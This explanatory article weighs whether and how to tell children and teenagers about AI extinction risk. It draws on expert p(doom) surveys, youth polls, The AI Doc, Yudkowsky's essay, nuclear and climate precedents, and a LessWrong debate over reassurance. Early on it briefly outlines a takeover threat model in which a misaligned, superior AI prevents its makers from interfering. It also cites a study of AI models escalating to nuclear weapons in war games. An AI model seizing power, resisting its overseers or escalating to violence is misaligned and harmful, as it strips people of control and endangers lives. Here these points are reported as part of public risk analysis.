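# Whether and how to talk to young people about AI doom

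## The claim that today's children may not grow up

"AI doom" is an informal name for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) killing everyone or permanently ending human control of the future. "Extinction risk" is a narrower and more exact term for the chance that AI kills all humans. People who worry about either are mostly thinking of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task.

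Worry about AI doom is no longer fringe. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a short statement urging the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it with similar warnings from the heads of AI companies. Some people in the field go further and say that a girl now in elementary school may not live to grow up. This is one kind of doom messaging, which means public statements that present AI doom as likely or near, whatever their accuracy or motive.

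### Why some researchers expect doom, and how likely they think it is

People who make this claim argue from how modern AI systems are built. Engineers train a very large array of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing the system's behavior line by line, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals the system has. If such a system ended up pursuing something its makers did not intend, and were far more capable than they are, it would have reasons to stop them from interfering and the means to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has been warning about this for more than twenty years, adds that nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

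AI researchers as a group accept some of these steps more readily than others. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked them about a version of the first part, in which advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Researchers were less sure about the later steps. Of eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

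A person's estimate of the probability of doom is called their p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published figures from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yudkowsky above 95%. People define doom differently, some as extinction and others as a permanent loss of control. The 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could fall well short of killing everyone. Many of the figures also lack a time span, so they are of very little use in judging the risk to a particular child.

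Surveys at least put the same questions to many people. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at top AI venues, and they published the results two years later. The median estimate of the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that one wording covered only the next hundred years. Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Their answers are now three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

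In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100. The median among AI experts in the study was 3%.

The most recent expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10. They are for an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, a broader category than extinction. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%.

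Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before anyone had spoken at a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment fell in the 40–60% band. Such audiences are largely self-selected. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Low estimates could therefore partly reflect unfamiliarity with the argument, but it could equally be that the people who study the argument closely are those who found it persuasive to begin with. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes the results of putting the survey question to 241 models. Since such models learn from human writing,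 their answers are probably better read as an echo of the debate than as separate evidence.

### From a lost tooth to high school

The best-known early statement about a child is in an essay that Yudkowsky published in TIME on March 29, 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which he thought was far too little. The essay includes an email from his partner, whose daughter had lost a tooth on the day that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored very high on standardized tests. His partner wrote of grief and said that "it's all going too fast," but did not say that the girl would die. Yudkowsky makes that fear explicit in the next paragraph, describing a parent who watches her daughter lose her first tooth, "thinking she's not going to get a chance to grow up".

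In the essay, Yudkowsky expects that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, every human will die shortly afterward. He gives no date, so the sentence about the daughter also depends on a short timeline, the belief that AI this powerful will arrive soon.

A similar idea appeared three years later in the film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in the United States on March 27, 2026. It follows its director, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father and wants to know whether this is a good time to have a child. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for AI regulation, tells Roher he knows people who work on AI risk and who "don't expect their children to make it to high school". Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar, quotes the line in full in a newspaper commentary reviewing the film.

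Harris passes on the beliefs of unnamed people without giving a probability or reasons, and nobody can ask them what they meant. Other people in the film speak for themselves about children. Asked about having any, Yudkowsky answers, "In some other world than this world, sure." But a fairly modest risk might justify deciding not to become a parent, so his answer is not a forecast about children who already exist.

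In *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*, an interview for the US radio network NPR, Steve Inskeep raised the high-school line with Harris. Harris replied that "AI carries so much risk" and cited a university study in which leading AI models playing war games escalated to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. He did not say who the parents were or how likely they thought the outcome was, and the conversation turned to the concentration of wealth. The study is some evidence that current models escalate in simulated crises. That tendency would endanger children only if someone gave such models real weapons, and it does not explain why a parent would expect the end within a decade.

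Harris's larger defense, given in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, is the hope that the film will do for AI what the 1983 television film *The Day After* did for nuclear war. That is a reason to move an audience, but it adds no support for this particular line.

Two reviews of the film also make the line sound stronger than it was. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, still attributes it to friends of Harris, but also describes people who know far more than the reader does and who fear for their children's existence "within the next decade". Yung-Coak (2026), in *Are you an apocalyptist or an optimist?*, a review in a magazine that teenagers write and edit, attributes it to the film's interviewees, speaking about their own children. At least one young viewer therefore took Harris's report of what some acquaintances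 believe as the experts' own testimony.

### What the claim implies for a six-year-old

A girl who is six in 2026 would start high school at about fourteen, in 2034, and turn eighteen in 2038. If AI is the reason her parents do not expect her to reach high school, then in the ordinary sense of "expect" they put the chance of doom within about eight years above 50%. If the risk were the same every year, it would have to be more than 8% a year to reach that total.

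The upper end of the researchers' medians is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone over the next century. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of this happening within twelve years is 1 − 0.9^(12/100), or about 1.3%. Within eight years it is about 0.8%, roughly one sixtieth of the probability that the parents must believe.

The even spread is convenient but doubtful. Almost nobody who expects AI doom thinks of it as a steady hazard, because the danger depends on a technology that does not exist yet. The risk should be close to zero until AI is powerful enough, high around the time that it arrives, and perhaps low again afterward if people survive and have working safeguards. Two people who agree on 25% for the century can therefore disagree about how much of that risk falls within the girl's childhood. It would be most of it for someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s,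 and hardly any for someone who expects it in the 2060s. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* lean toward later dates. Their median year for a majority of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists is 2050, when she will be thirty.

A straight line between the institute's median risk forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives a rough check on the claim. The last row of the table shows ordinary childhood mortality, rounded from the National Center for Health Statistics' recent US life tables.

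| Assumption | Chance before she is 14 | Chance before she is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who do not expect her to reach high school | over 50% | over 50% |
| 10% over a century, the same risk every year | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| The same catastrophe, slow progress | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Death from any cause, US life tables | 0.1% | 0.3% |

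The two catastrophe rows overstate a child's own risk of dying, since most people could survive an event of that size. The researchers' 10% also overstates it, because it includes futures in which humans lose control but survive.

The smaller numbers still matter. An American six-year-old has about a 0.3% chance of dying before eighteen from all causes together. A 1.3% risk would be four or five times that, and a parent could reasonably find it alarming. But telling a child about a risk of that size is very different from saying "you will probably not reach high school".

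The strong claim is also coherent. Someone who is 80% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2034, and who thinks it more than 62.5% likely to kill everyone at once if it does, should put the chance of both happening above 50%. Yudkowsky's published estimate of the second probability is well above 62.5%. But the claim requires both a very short timeline and a very high p(doom), and few of the experts in these surveys seem to hold both.

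### Objections to speaking this way

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes companies that publish alarming scenarios about their own products, a practice he calls "doom trolling." His example is an Anthropic report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He likens it to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport argues that if the companies believe what they say, they are morally obliged to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money.

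Campaigners like Yudkowsky are not Newport's target, and they already demand the halt that he says honest belief would require. His dilemma for the companies leaves out a position that some of them profess: that the risk is serious but well short of certain, that others will build the technology anyway, and that a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one. This position is probably self-serving in part, but it may still be sincere. A reader replying to Newport points out that oil companies knew about the harm their product would do and concealed it, and it is hard to want AI companies to do the same. Newport also says that doom trolling damages the mental health of tens of millions of people, but he gives no measurements.

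Costanza-Chock makes a different complaint, that talk of future children draws attention away from children being harmed now. On the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. US forces used AI software to identify targets in that campaign. The families of the children who were killed already know that their children will not reach high school. The commentary does not show that software picked the school as a target, and the filmmakers had finished the film before the war. The complaint fairly criticizes what the film leaves out, but it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

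Some of the discomfort comes from people who take the risk seriously. On the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement that hosts much of the debate on AI risk, a user called tcelferact wrote that titles like "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" were "extremely tough emotionally" and a reason to visit less often. The user explicitly rejected self-censorship about how bad things are, but asked writers to work out what they want readers to do with the information. The user approved of the TIME essay on those grounds because, though harrowing, it ends in a political demand. The first person to reply put truth ahead of mood wherever the two conflict. Another commenter thought despair was the least useful response and moral outrage a better one, but conceded that outrage feeds tribalism and can lead to violence.

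The test is sensible for adults on a forum. It works less well for the high-school line, which by itself includes no call to action, and even less well when the listener is a ten-year-old who can't vote or change jobs.

Some argue that people who believe the danger is real still owe the public a plain warning. Yudkowsky writes in TIME that many AI researchers expect a catastrophe and that more of them will say so in private than in public. Outsiders who first hear about the risk often respond that perhaps nobody should build such AI, and Yudkowsky thinks they deserve to know how bad the situation is. On this view, warnings should mention children because policymakers will accept measures that require great sacrifice only once they understand that their own children are at risk.

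Readers of the essay disagreed about whether that works. In the EA Forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter showed the essay to four friends outside the movement. One took the danger seriously and wanted AI development drastically slowed. Another favored safeguards but found the essay overwrought. A different commenter worried that if a few years pass and nothing terrible happens, the next alarm will be harder to raise. A forecast about whether children will reach high school is especially vulnerable to this problem because everyone can check it by a known date. If today's six-year-olds are in ninth grade in 2034, a speaker who gave a probability of 60% can point out that this was never a certainty, but Harris's acquaintances, who gave no probability, would have a harder time explaining themselves.

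## What is known about young people's fear and its effects

Newport gave no measurements for his claim that alarming talk about AI harms mental health. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, also gave none for his narrower version of the claim. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), he said that "a small proportion of high school students" are depressed because they have read that AI will take jobs and "basically cause human extinction".

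This may well be true. American high schools have more than 15 million students, so even one in a thousand would be over 15,000 teenagers. But LeCun names no study or clinician, and finding depressed students who fear extinction is much easier than showing that reading about extinction caused their depression. If one student in seven is depressed and four in ten worry about extinction, then about 6% of students would be both depressed and worried even if the worry had no effect on mood, and anyone who works with teenagers would meet many of them.

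To test the claim, researchers would have to measure depression on a clinical scale, either in the same students over time or in similar students who had and had not come across the message. No such study about AI and extinction seems to exist. LeCun also mentions jobs in the same sentence, so some of the students he describes could be depressed mostly about work.

Part of the reassurance that came with the claim is out of date. LeCun told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and would not reach human level for quite a while. Later in 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so a teenager who felt better because they thought AI could not reason has lost that comfort. Strong reasoning does not make extinction likely, though, and LeCun has other arguments, such as that AI executives have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

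### What surveys of young people measure

Young people have clearly become more negative about AI. *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (Route Fifty, 2026) reports the results of a Gallup survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, conducted in early 2026. The share who said AI made them hopeful fell from 27% to 18% in a year, while the share who said it made them angry rose from 22% to 31%. Anxiety was more common, at 42%, but had hardly changed. If doom messaging were making this generation steadily more anxious, that figure should have risen, although Gallup finished interviewing three weeks before *The AI Doc* opened.

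Gallup's Zach Hrynowski suspects that the anger comes from students who have paid for years of college and now see AI disrupting the industry they trained for. He calls this a working theory, but other surveys fit it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 69% of people aged 16 to 29 were worried about the economic impact of job losses.

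Younger teenagers have similar concerns. Compare the Cloud's *AI Anxiety Among Teens as 36% Worry It Will Take Their Jobs* (2026) reports a BBC Bitesize survey in which 36% of 13- to 16-year-olds worried that AI would eliminate the careers they were planning. A February report by Pew Research Center (2026) is mostly about how American teenagers use chatbots, which 64% do. Some mentioned jobs when they described their worries in their own words.

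These answers depend heavily on the wording. YouGov (2026) found in May that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 29% of the same age group worried about losing their own job or hours. The center also asked adults about AI's likely effect on thirteen areas of life, including household utility bills but not human survival.

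Some young people are hopeful about AI. In YouGov's May poll, under-30s were the most optimistic age group about its long-term effects, though only 33% of them were optimistic. King's College London found that 43% of university students think AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the general public.

Two studies look more closely at career worries in particular groups. Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 students at the University of Toronto. In a questionnaire beforehand, 28 students rated how much stress AI caused them about their career prospects, and the average was 4.54 out of 7. The paper reports that 23 of them gave a 4 or higher, but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, and only 11 went above it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, in *Early Career Researcher Responses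 to AI in Math* (October 2026), surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. These mathematicians are adults, and they are reacting to what AI has already done in their field.

Far fewer polls ask about anything close to extinction, and none seems to have asked minors about extinction itself. The closest for minors is a 2024 poll of Americans aged 13 to 18 by YouGov and the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group. TIME reported that 47% were concerned about advanced AI escaping human control, fewer than were concerned about misinformation (59%) or deepfakes (58%). The 47% may include teenagers who don't think an escaped AI would kill everyone, and others who are only mildly concerned.

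In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 43% of respondents aged 18 to 29 were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows this result alongside those from the other surveys.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, reported by Route Fifty | 1,572 Americans aged 14–29, February 24 to March 4, 2026 | How AI makes them feel | 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited, 18% hopeful |
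| Pew, reported by McClain and Park | 3,488 US adults, June 22–28, 2026 | Feelings about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" | 55% of under-30s more concerned than excited |
| BBC Bitesize, reported by Compare the Cloud | 4,500 people aged 13–16, 2026 | AI eliminating the careers they plan | 36% worried |
| King’s College London | 1,002 people in Britain aged 16–29, April 16–27, 2026 | "The economic impact of job losses caused by AI" | 69% worried |
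| Center for Youth and AI, reported by TIME | 1,017 Americans aged 13–18, July and August 2024 | Advanced AI escaping human control | 47% concerned |
| YouGov | 282 Americans aged 18–29, March 31 to April 2, 2026 | AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" | 43% concerned |

### Are young adults more afraid of extinction than they were?

Young adults no longer seem to be more worried than adults in general about AI ending humanity. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about it, twice the share among people 65 and over. By the spring of 2026, the figure for under-30s was 43%, slightly below the 45% for adults of all ages.

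Some of that fall is probably noise. With 282 respondents under 30, the 2026 figure could be off by seven or eight points, and in 2023 YouGov asked different questions before this one. Concern among all adults was almost the same in the two polls, although in between it dipped to 37% in March 2025 and recovered to 43% by June (YouGov, 2025). Still, young adults' fear of extinction has not visibly risen after three years of warnings, some very prominent.

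In the 2023 poll, YouGov first asked adults about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% were concerned. When it later named AI as the cause, 46% were. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that humanity will end, so the second number should not be larger. Naming a cause seems to make people say they are worried about it, and a poll that named extinction to thirteen-year-olds would probably have the same effect.

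Many young adults in 2023 were worried about more than AI. Among adults under 30, 62% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, and 30% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years. Among all adults, AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, well behind nuclear weapons and world war.

People who fear extinction from AI and people who feel uneasy about AI in general may be partly different groups. In 2023, 63% of adults who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Gallup's 2026 survey of young people found the reverse pattern for anxiety about AI, which 60% of non-users and 28% of daily users felt, according to Gizmodo. This is weak evidence because the two polls differ in year, age group and question. It also doesn't show that using AI calms people down, since those who dislike it tend to avoid it.

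### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some critics of doom messaging fear violence more than depression. On April 10, 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI head Sam Altman, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old from Texas. He was carrying a text about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to court documents described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). On July 8 a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether the evidence justifies a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, 2026). New details about his mental health also emerged that day.

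*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized the movement against AI. She said that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody calls for violence. In her view, people who keep insisting that extinction is imminent should not be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She also pointed to a lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025, after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had made threats.

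PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, replied that the accused man had never held a role in the group. He had posted 34 messages on its public forum in about two years, and none contained an explicit call to violence. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organization PauseAI US, said its rules clearly prohibit violence and that she had expelled Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI said the accused man had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he went quiet after being told firmly that it would.

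Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping together people who want to destroy technology and people who want to regulate or pause it. He thinks that ignoring the second group's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, extremism. One of Stop AI's leaders similarly said that peaceful organizing gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

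One case cannot show whether the warnings lead to violence, because nobody can tell whether this defendant would have been violent without these ideas or would have found another cause. The case came to attention because of the attack, while people who read the same warnings and did nothing violent don't make the news. If YouGov is right that 15% of Americans under 30 are very concerned about AI ending humanity, that is seven or eight million people. Weiss-Blatt could still be right that the rhetoric pushes a very small number of people to violence, and even a very small proportion of so large an audience would matter. To establish that, researchers would need many cases and a comparison group.

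### What happened with nuclear war

Teenagers have grown up with talk of the end of the world before. In the early 1980s, researchers studied children's fear of nuclear war, but their early surveys were weak. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack questioned more than a thousand students for the American Psychiatric Association, but they chose schools by availability rather than drawing a representative sample, and their questionnaire was about nuclear matters.

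Better evidence came from Monitoring the Future, a yearly survey of a national sample of high school seniors. Gregory Diamond and Jerald Bachman used it to show that worry about nuclear war rose steeply from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. By then about a third of seniors agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be humanity's fate within their lifetime. Those students are now about sixty and humanity has survived, which may mean that they overestimated the danger or that the world was lucky.

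Most of this research measured how common the fear was, and very little of it could show lasting harm. One exception is a Finnish study by Kari Poikolainen and colleagues, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults* (2004). They followed high school students for five years, and those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a disorder such as depression or anxiety at the end. This comes closest to supporting LeCun's claim, but the study's design doesn't justify the word "increases" in the title. A teenager with an anxious temperament is more likely both to dwell on nuclear war and to become ill later, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that.

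About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and Harris hopes to repeat its effect. Researchers including the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak questioned people before and after the broadcast, and generally found that opinions changed less than the advance publicity had suggested they would. Viewers had chosen to watch, and the publicity reached everyone, so these comparisons cannot cleanly isolate the film's effect. The studies also mostly measured what adults thought about nuclear policy, so they are a poor guide to how a frightened child felt a year later.

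The comparison with AI has limits too. In 1983, nuclear weapons existed and could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the open question was whether leaders would use them. The kind of AI that people fear could cause extinction does not exist yet, and experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous at all. An adult in 1983 could honestly tell a child that both sides had strong reasons never to start a nuclear war, but there is no equally simple answer about AI.

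### What happened with climate change

Climate change is a more recent comparison, and the messages are very similar. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Ritchie describes a spokesperson for the protest group Extinction Rebellion telling schoolchildren that adults should now ask them, "What are you going to do if you grow up?"

Hannah Ritchie, a researcher who writes about climate data, also describes what was then the largest international survey of young people's climate fears. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. 56% said climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed", and three-quarters said it made them think the future is frightening. In *Even With Climate Change, the World Isn't Doomed*, Lomborg (2021) cites the survey's finding that more than 45% said worry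 about the climate affected their daily life.

Ritchie warns that respondents may not all mean the same thing by "doomed" and that some may have felt led to an answer. A reader of her post noticed that every statement respondents were given was negative. The reports of trouble in daily life are more worrying than agreement with the "doomed" statement, but they rely on respondents' own judgment of what caused the trouble. Hickman and colleagues questioned people only once, so they could not separate the effect of alarming messages from the effects of floods and heat waves or an anxious disposition.

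In her best-known statement on the subject, the 2021 WIRED article *Stop Telling Kids They'll Die From Climate Change*, Ritchie argues that telling children this is cruel, wrong, and ineffective at getting anything done. She wants adults to acknowledge the problem, talk about what people can do, and present that work as a chance to build something better rather than as a sacrifice. Her evidence about the harm comes from the survey and from desperate emails that young people send her, not from any experiment with different messages.

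The three parts of this argument do not apply equally well to AI. The charge of cruelty depends little on the probabilities, at least with small children, who can do nothing with the information. It is harder to call a prediction of AI doom wrong. Ritchie's later *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* cites a scientific consensus that has moved away from the most extreme scenarios, and projections of 2.5°C to 3°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies. But estimates of AI doom run from almost zero to near certainty. Telling children that AI will probably kill them contradicts most of the surveyed experts, but telling them that the risk is serious does not.

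Ritchie can tell young people about changes that are already happening, such as low-carbon energy and cleaner transport, and most of them can take some part. But the main proposals for preventing AI doom are aimed at governments and a few companies. A sixteen-year-old can do much less about those, which may make the same frightening message harder to bear.

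## A public argument over reassurance

Much of the debate on AI risk takes place on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Around New Year 2026, a professor who works for OpenAI tried to comfort the site's young readers, and many of them objected. Most people on the site already take AI doom seriously, so the exchange is a poor guide to what teenagers in general think. But such long exchanges between a reassuring adult and the people he hopes to reassure are rare.

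### "Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse"

In December 2025 a student named Parv, who also does AI safety research, posted an essay under this title. He wrote that over one semester Anthropic's AI system Claude had gone from not understanding his homework to solving it easily. He could now build research tools in minutes, and he had stopped going to lectures because he could no longer justify the time. Students in the row ahead of him ignored the professor and messaged hiring managers, hoping to escape "the permanent underclass", meaning people whom automation would leave with no way to earn a living or move up.

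Much of the essay is about work and study, but Parv was also afraid of extinction. For months he would look at a leaf or a building and cry because he did not want the world to end. He wondered whether his youngest cousin would get to finish high school. This is close to the line Harris repeated in *The AI Doc*, but Parv offered it as a worry, not a forecast. He also showed some freshmen graphs of AI progress and asked them to extrapolate. They fell silent, and he was nervous that he had scared them "without many good solutions".

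The essay expresses grief, but it also says that Parv felt very lucky to be alive at such a time and that people told him he looked happier than he had in months. He later told commenters that the essay had come across as more depressed than he intended.

One reply came from a 15-year-old in the first year of high school, who found it bizarre to watch people in their twenties and thirties talk as if only those decades of life were uncertain. The student doubted that high school would be normal, let alone college, and thought that something like superintelligence would more likely than not exist before graduation. The student also questioned whether it was worth preparing for exams that might be irrelevant in five years. This timeline is far shorter than that of most surveyed experts, but the student did not predict dying. The student was distressed at having to plan for a world that might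 be gone, while nobody nearby seemed to notice.

A 35-year-old moderator featured the essay because it suggested that people who grew up amid rapid change don't find it normal. The moderator found the present disorienting too, but had attributed this to remembering calmer years, and had presumed that people without such memories would be used to it. Some older readers were less convinced, and said that being twenty had always felt this way or that they had grown up expecting nuclear war.

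### The 1−X argument

Boaz Barak is a professor of computer science at Harvard and works at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. He first commented under the essay that Parv was "extremely likely" to live through his thirties and forties, and probably past 100. He then gave his reasons in a separate post, *You will be OK*.

Barak advises people who can do nothing about doom to concentrate on the chance that it won't happen, because their choices still matter in that case. He points out that a generation of Americans and Russians grew up with a real chance of total nuclear war and still went about their lives. Where people have some control, as with car accidents, he recommends taking sensible precautions like wearing a seat belt and then putting the danger out of mind. He thinks companies and societies should worry about doom as long as its probability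 is clearly above zero, but that individuals should spend most of their time not worrying about it as long as the probability is clearly below one.

A little algebra shows why Barak could decline to debate p(doom). Let X be the probability of doom, and suppose a choice *a* gives you a life worth G(*a*) without doom and D with it. The expected value of *a* is (1−X)·G(*a*) + X·D. If your choice affects neither X nor D, the best option is the one with the highest G(*a*), whether X is 1% or 90%.

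In practice D depends on what you choose, because you live for some years before doom arrives. Suppose a student can either train for ten hard years or take an easier job now. Each year of training is worth 5 points to her and each of the forty years afterward is worth 9, while every year in the easier job is worth 7. Without doom, training is worth 410 points in total and the easier job 350. If doom comes just as she finishes training, the totals are 50 and 70. Training is the better bet unless X is above 75%.

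The numbers are invented, but many real choices probably work the same way. A 10% risk of doom would change few of them, while a 95% risk would change many. Barak's rule is therefore a much better guide to big decisions for someone who accepts the median estimates of AI researchers than for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky. It applies more widely as a guide to worry, since worry that leads to no useful action is harmful at any X.

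Several readers attacked the idea that X is beyond anyone's control. One wrote a sketch in which a ship's captain hears there is an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg and tells the crew to focus on the other 20%. Another called the post "quietism" and said it was at odds with civic duty in a democracy. Barak asked how it could be quietism when he had told readers to hold governments and companies, including his own, to account.

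The sketch misreads Barak, because a captain can steer and Barak was discussing dangers that you cannot change. But voters and young researchers do have some influence, though less than a captain has. Parv wrote that his own effect on the risk would almost certainly round down to zero. Even so, someone who cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a good reason to work on the problem but not to lie awake over it.

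### A prediction and a rule for living

So many readers complained about the title that Barak added an explanation on January 1, 2026. By "you will be OK" he partly meant a prediction that AI will most likely improve life for the vast majority of people, by about as much as it has improved since pre-industrial times, and that young LessWrong readers are well placed to thrive if they look after their health and don't panic. He also meant it as a "working hypothesis" for daily life, that people should live as if they will be OK even though in some possible futures nobody will be.

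He kept the shorter title, though he conceded that a more accurate one would have said that readers will most likely be OK and should in any case spend most of their time acting on that assumption.

A person can follow the rule without believing the prediction. One commenter on *You will be OK* thought doom more likely than not but still followed the rule, explaining that feeling the danger deeply made it harder to do useful work against it.

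The first complaint was that nobody can honestly and confidently say "you will be OK". The addendum addresses it for people who read that far, but a frightened teenager who sees only the title still reads a promise. Barak's wording also shifted between "most likely" and "extremely likely", the phrase he used with Parv. "Extremely likely" is a much stronger claim, since "most likely" could be true even if the chance of disaster were 40%. A reader asked him to put a number on "extremely likely", but neither the post nor the addendum has one.

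A close friend of Parv noticed that "OK" was also ambiguous. It could mean doing well yourself, with enough money and a fulfilling life, or it could mean that plus no catastrophe for anyone else. The friend thought Barak meant the first and Parv was mourning the loss of the second. The difference doesn't matter if AI kills everyone, but it does for disasters that a clever, well-placed student might survive.

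Another reader disputed the idea that a bad outcome deserves little thought because it is less likely than not. People avoid smoking and wear seat belts to guard against harms that are far less than 50% likely, and parents take precautions against much smaller risks. This reader thought a risk was "not worth thinking about" only if its probability was well under 1%. Barak replied that he had said much the same about seat belts, and the reader admitted missing it.

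They were right to agree, but the agreement makes the prediction less important. *Don't treat probabilities less than 0.5 as if they're 0*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that almost everyone in AI safety puts the chance of AI killing everyone below 50% and works on the problem anyway. A risk you can reduce deserves attention even when it is small, and Barak advises ignoring a risk you can't reduce even when it is large, so whether things will "most likely" go well doesn't settle either case.

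Another commenter objected on principle that "beliefs are for describing reality", however useful it might be to believe something else. Whether worrying is worthwhile has no bearing on whether anyone will be OK. The addendum helps a good deal here, because a person can act on a working hypothesis without believing it. The essay *Conviction without self-deception* describes a swimmer who can know she has a 17% chance of winning and still feel full of confidence on the platform. Barak is asking for something similar, though a 20-year-old may have to keep it up for decades rather than the swimmer's few minutes.

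### Who is doing the reassuring

Barak's personal position bothered many readers more than his logic did. One young commenter wrote that it is much easier to feel OK as a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at a leading AI company. The commenter compared hearing "we will be fine" from such a person to hearing it from someone on a hill while a tsunami approaches your village on the shore. Another said that Barak's work partly served to raise OpenAI's share value. A third suspected that AI companies select for optimists.

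Barak agreed that he was materially comfortable, but said this gave him almost no protection against extinction, because nobody is well protected against it. He accepted that students face much more uncertainty about work than a settled professor does.

Barak's reply is correct but incomplete. Money would not protect him or his two children, aged 13 and 19, if everyone died, but it is considerable protection against unemployment, which was a large part of what the young commenter feared. Readers also have a reason to discount his prediction, since he helps build the technology and has an interest in believing that it will turn out well. His job is no reason to reject the 1−X argument, though, because readers can check it for themselves.

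Selection also works in the other direction. One reader, who had believed in the risk since high school, warned others not to treat the mood on LessWrong as evidence about how worried to be, because people who have thought hard about AI doom and decided not to worry mostly don't post there.

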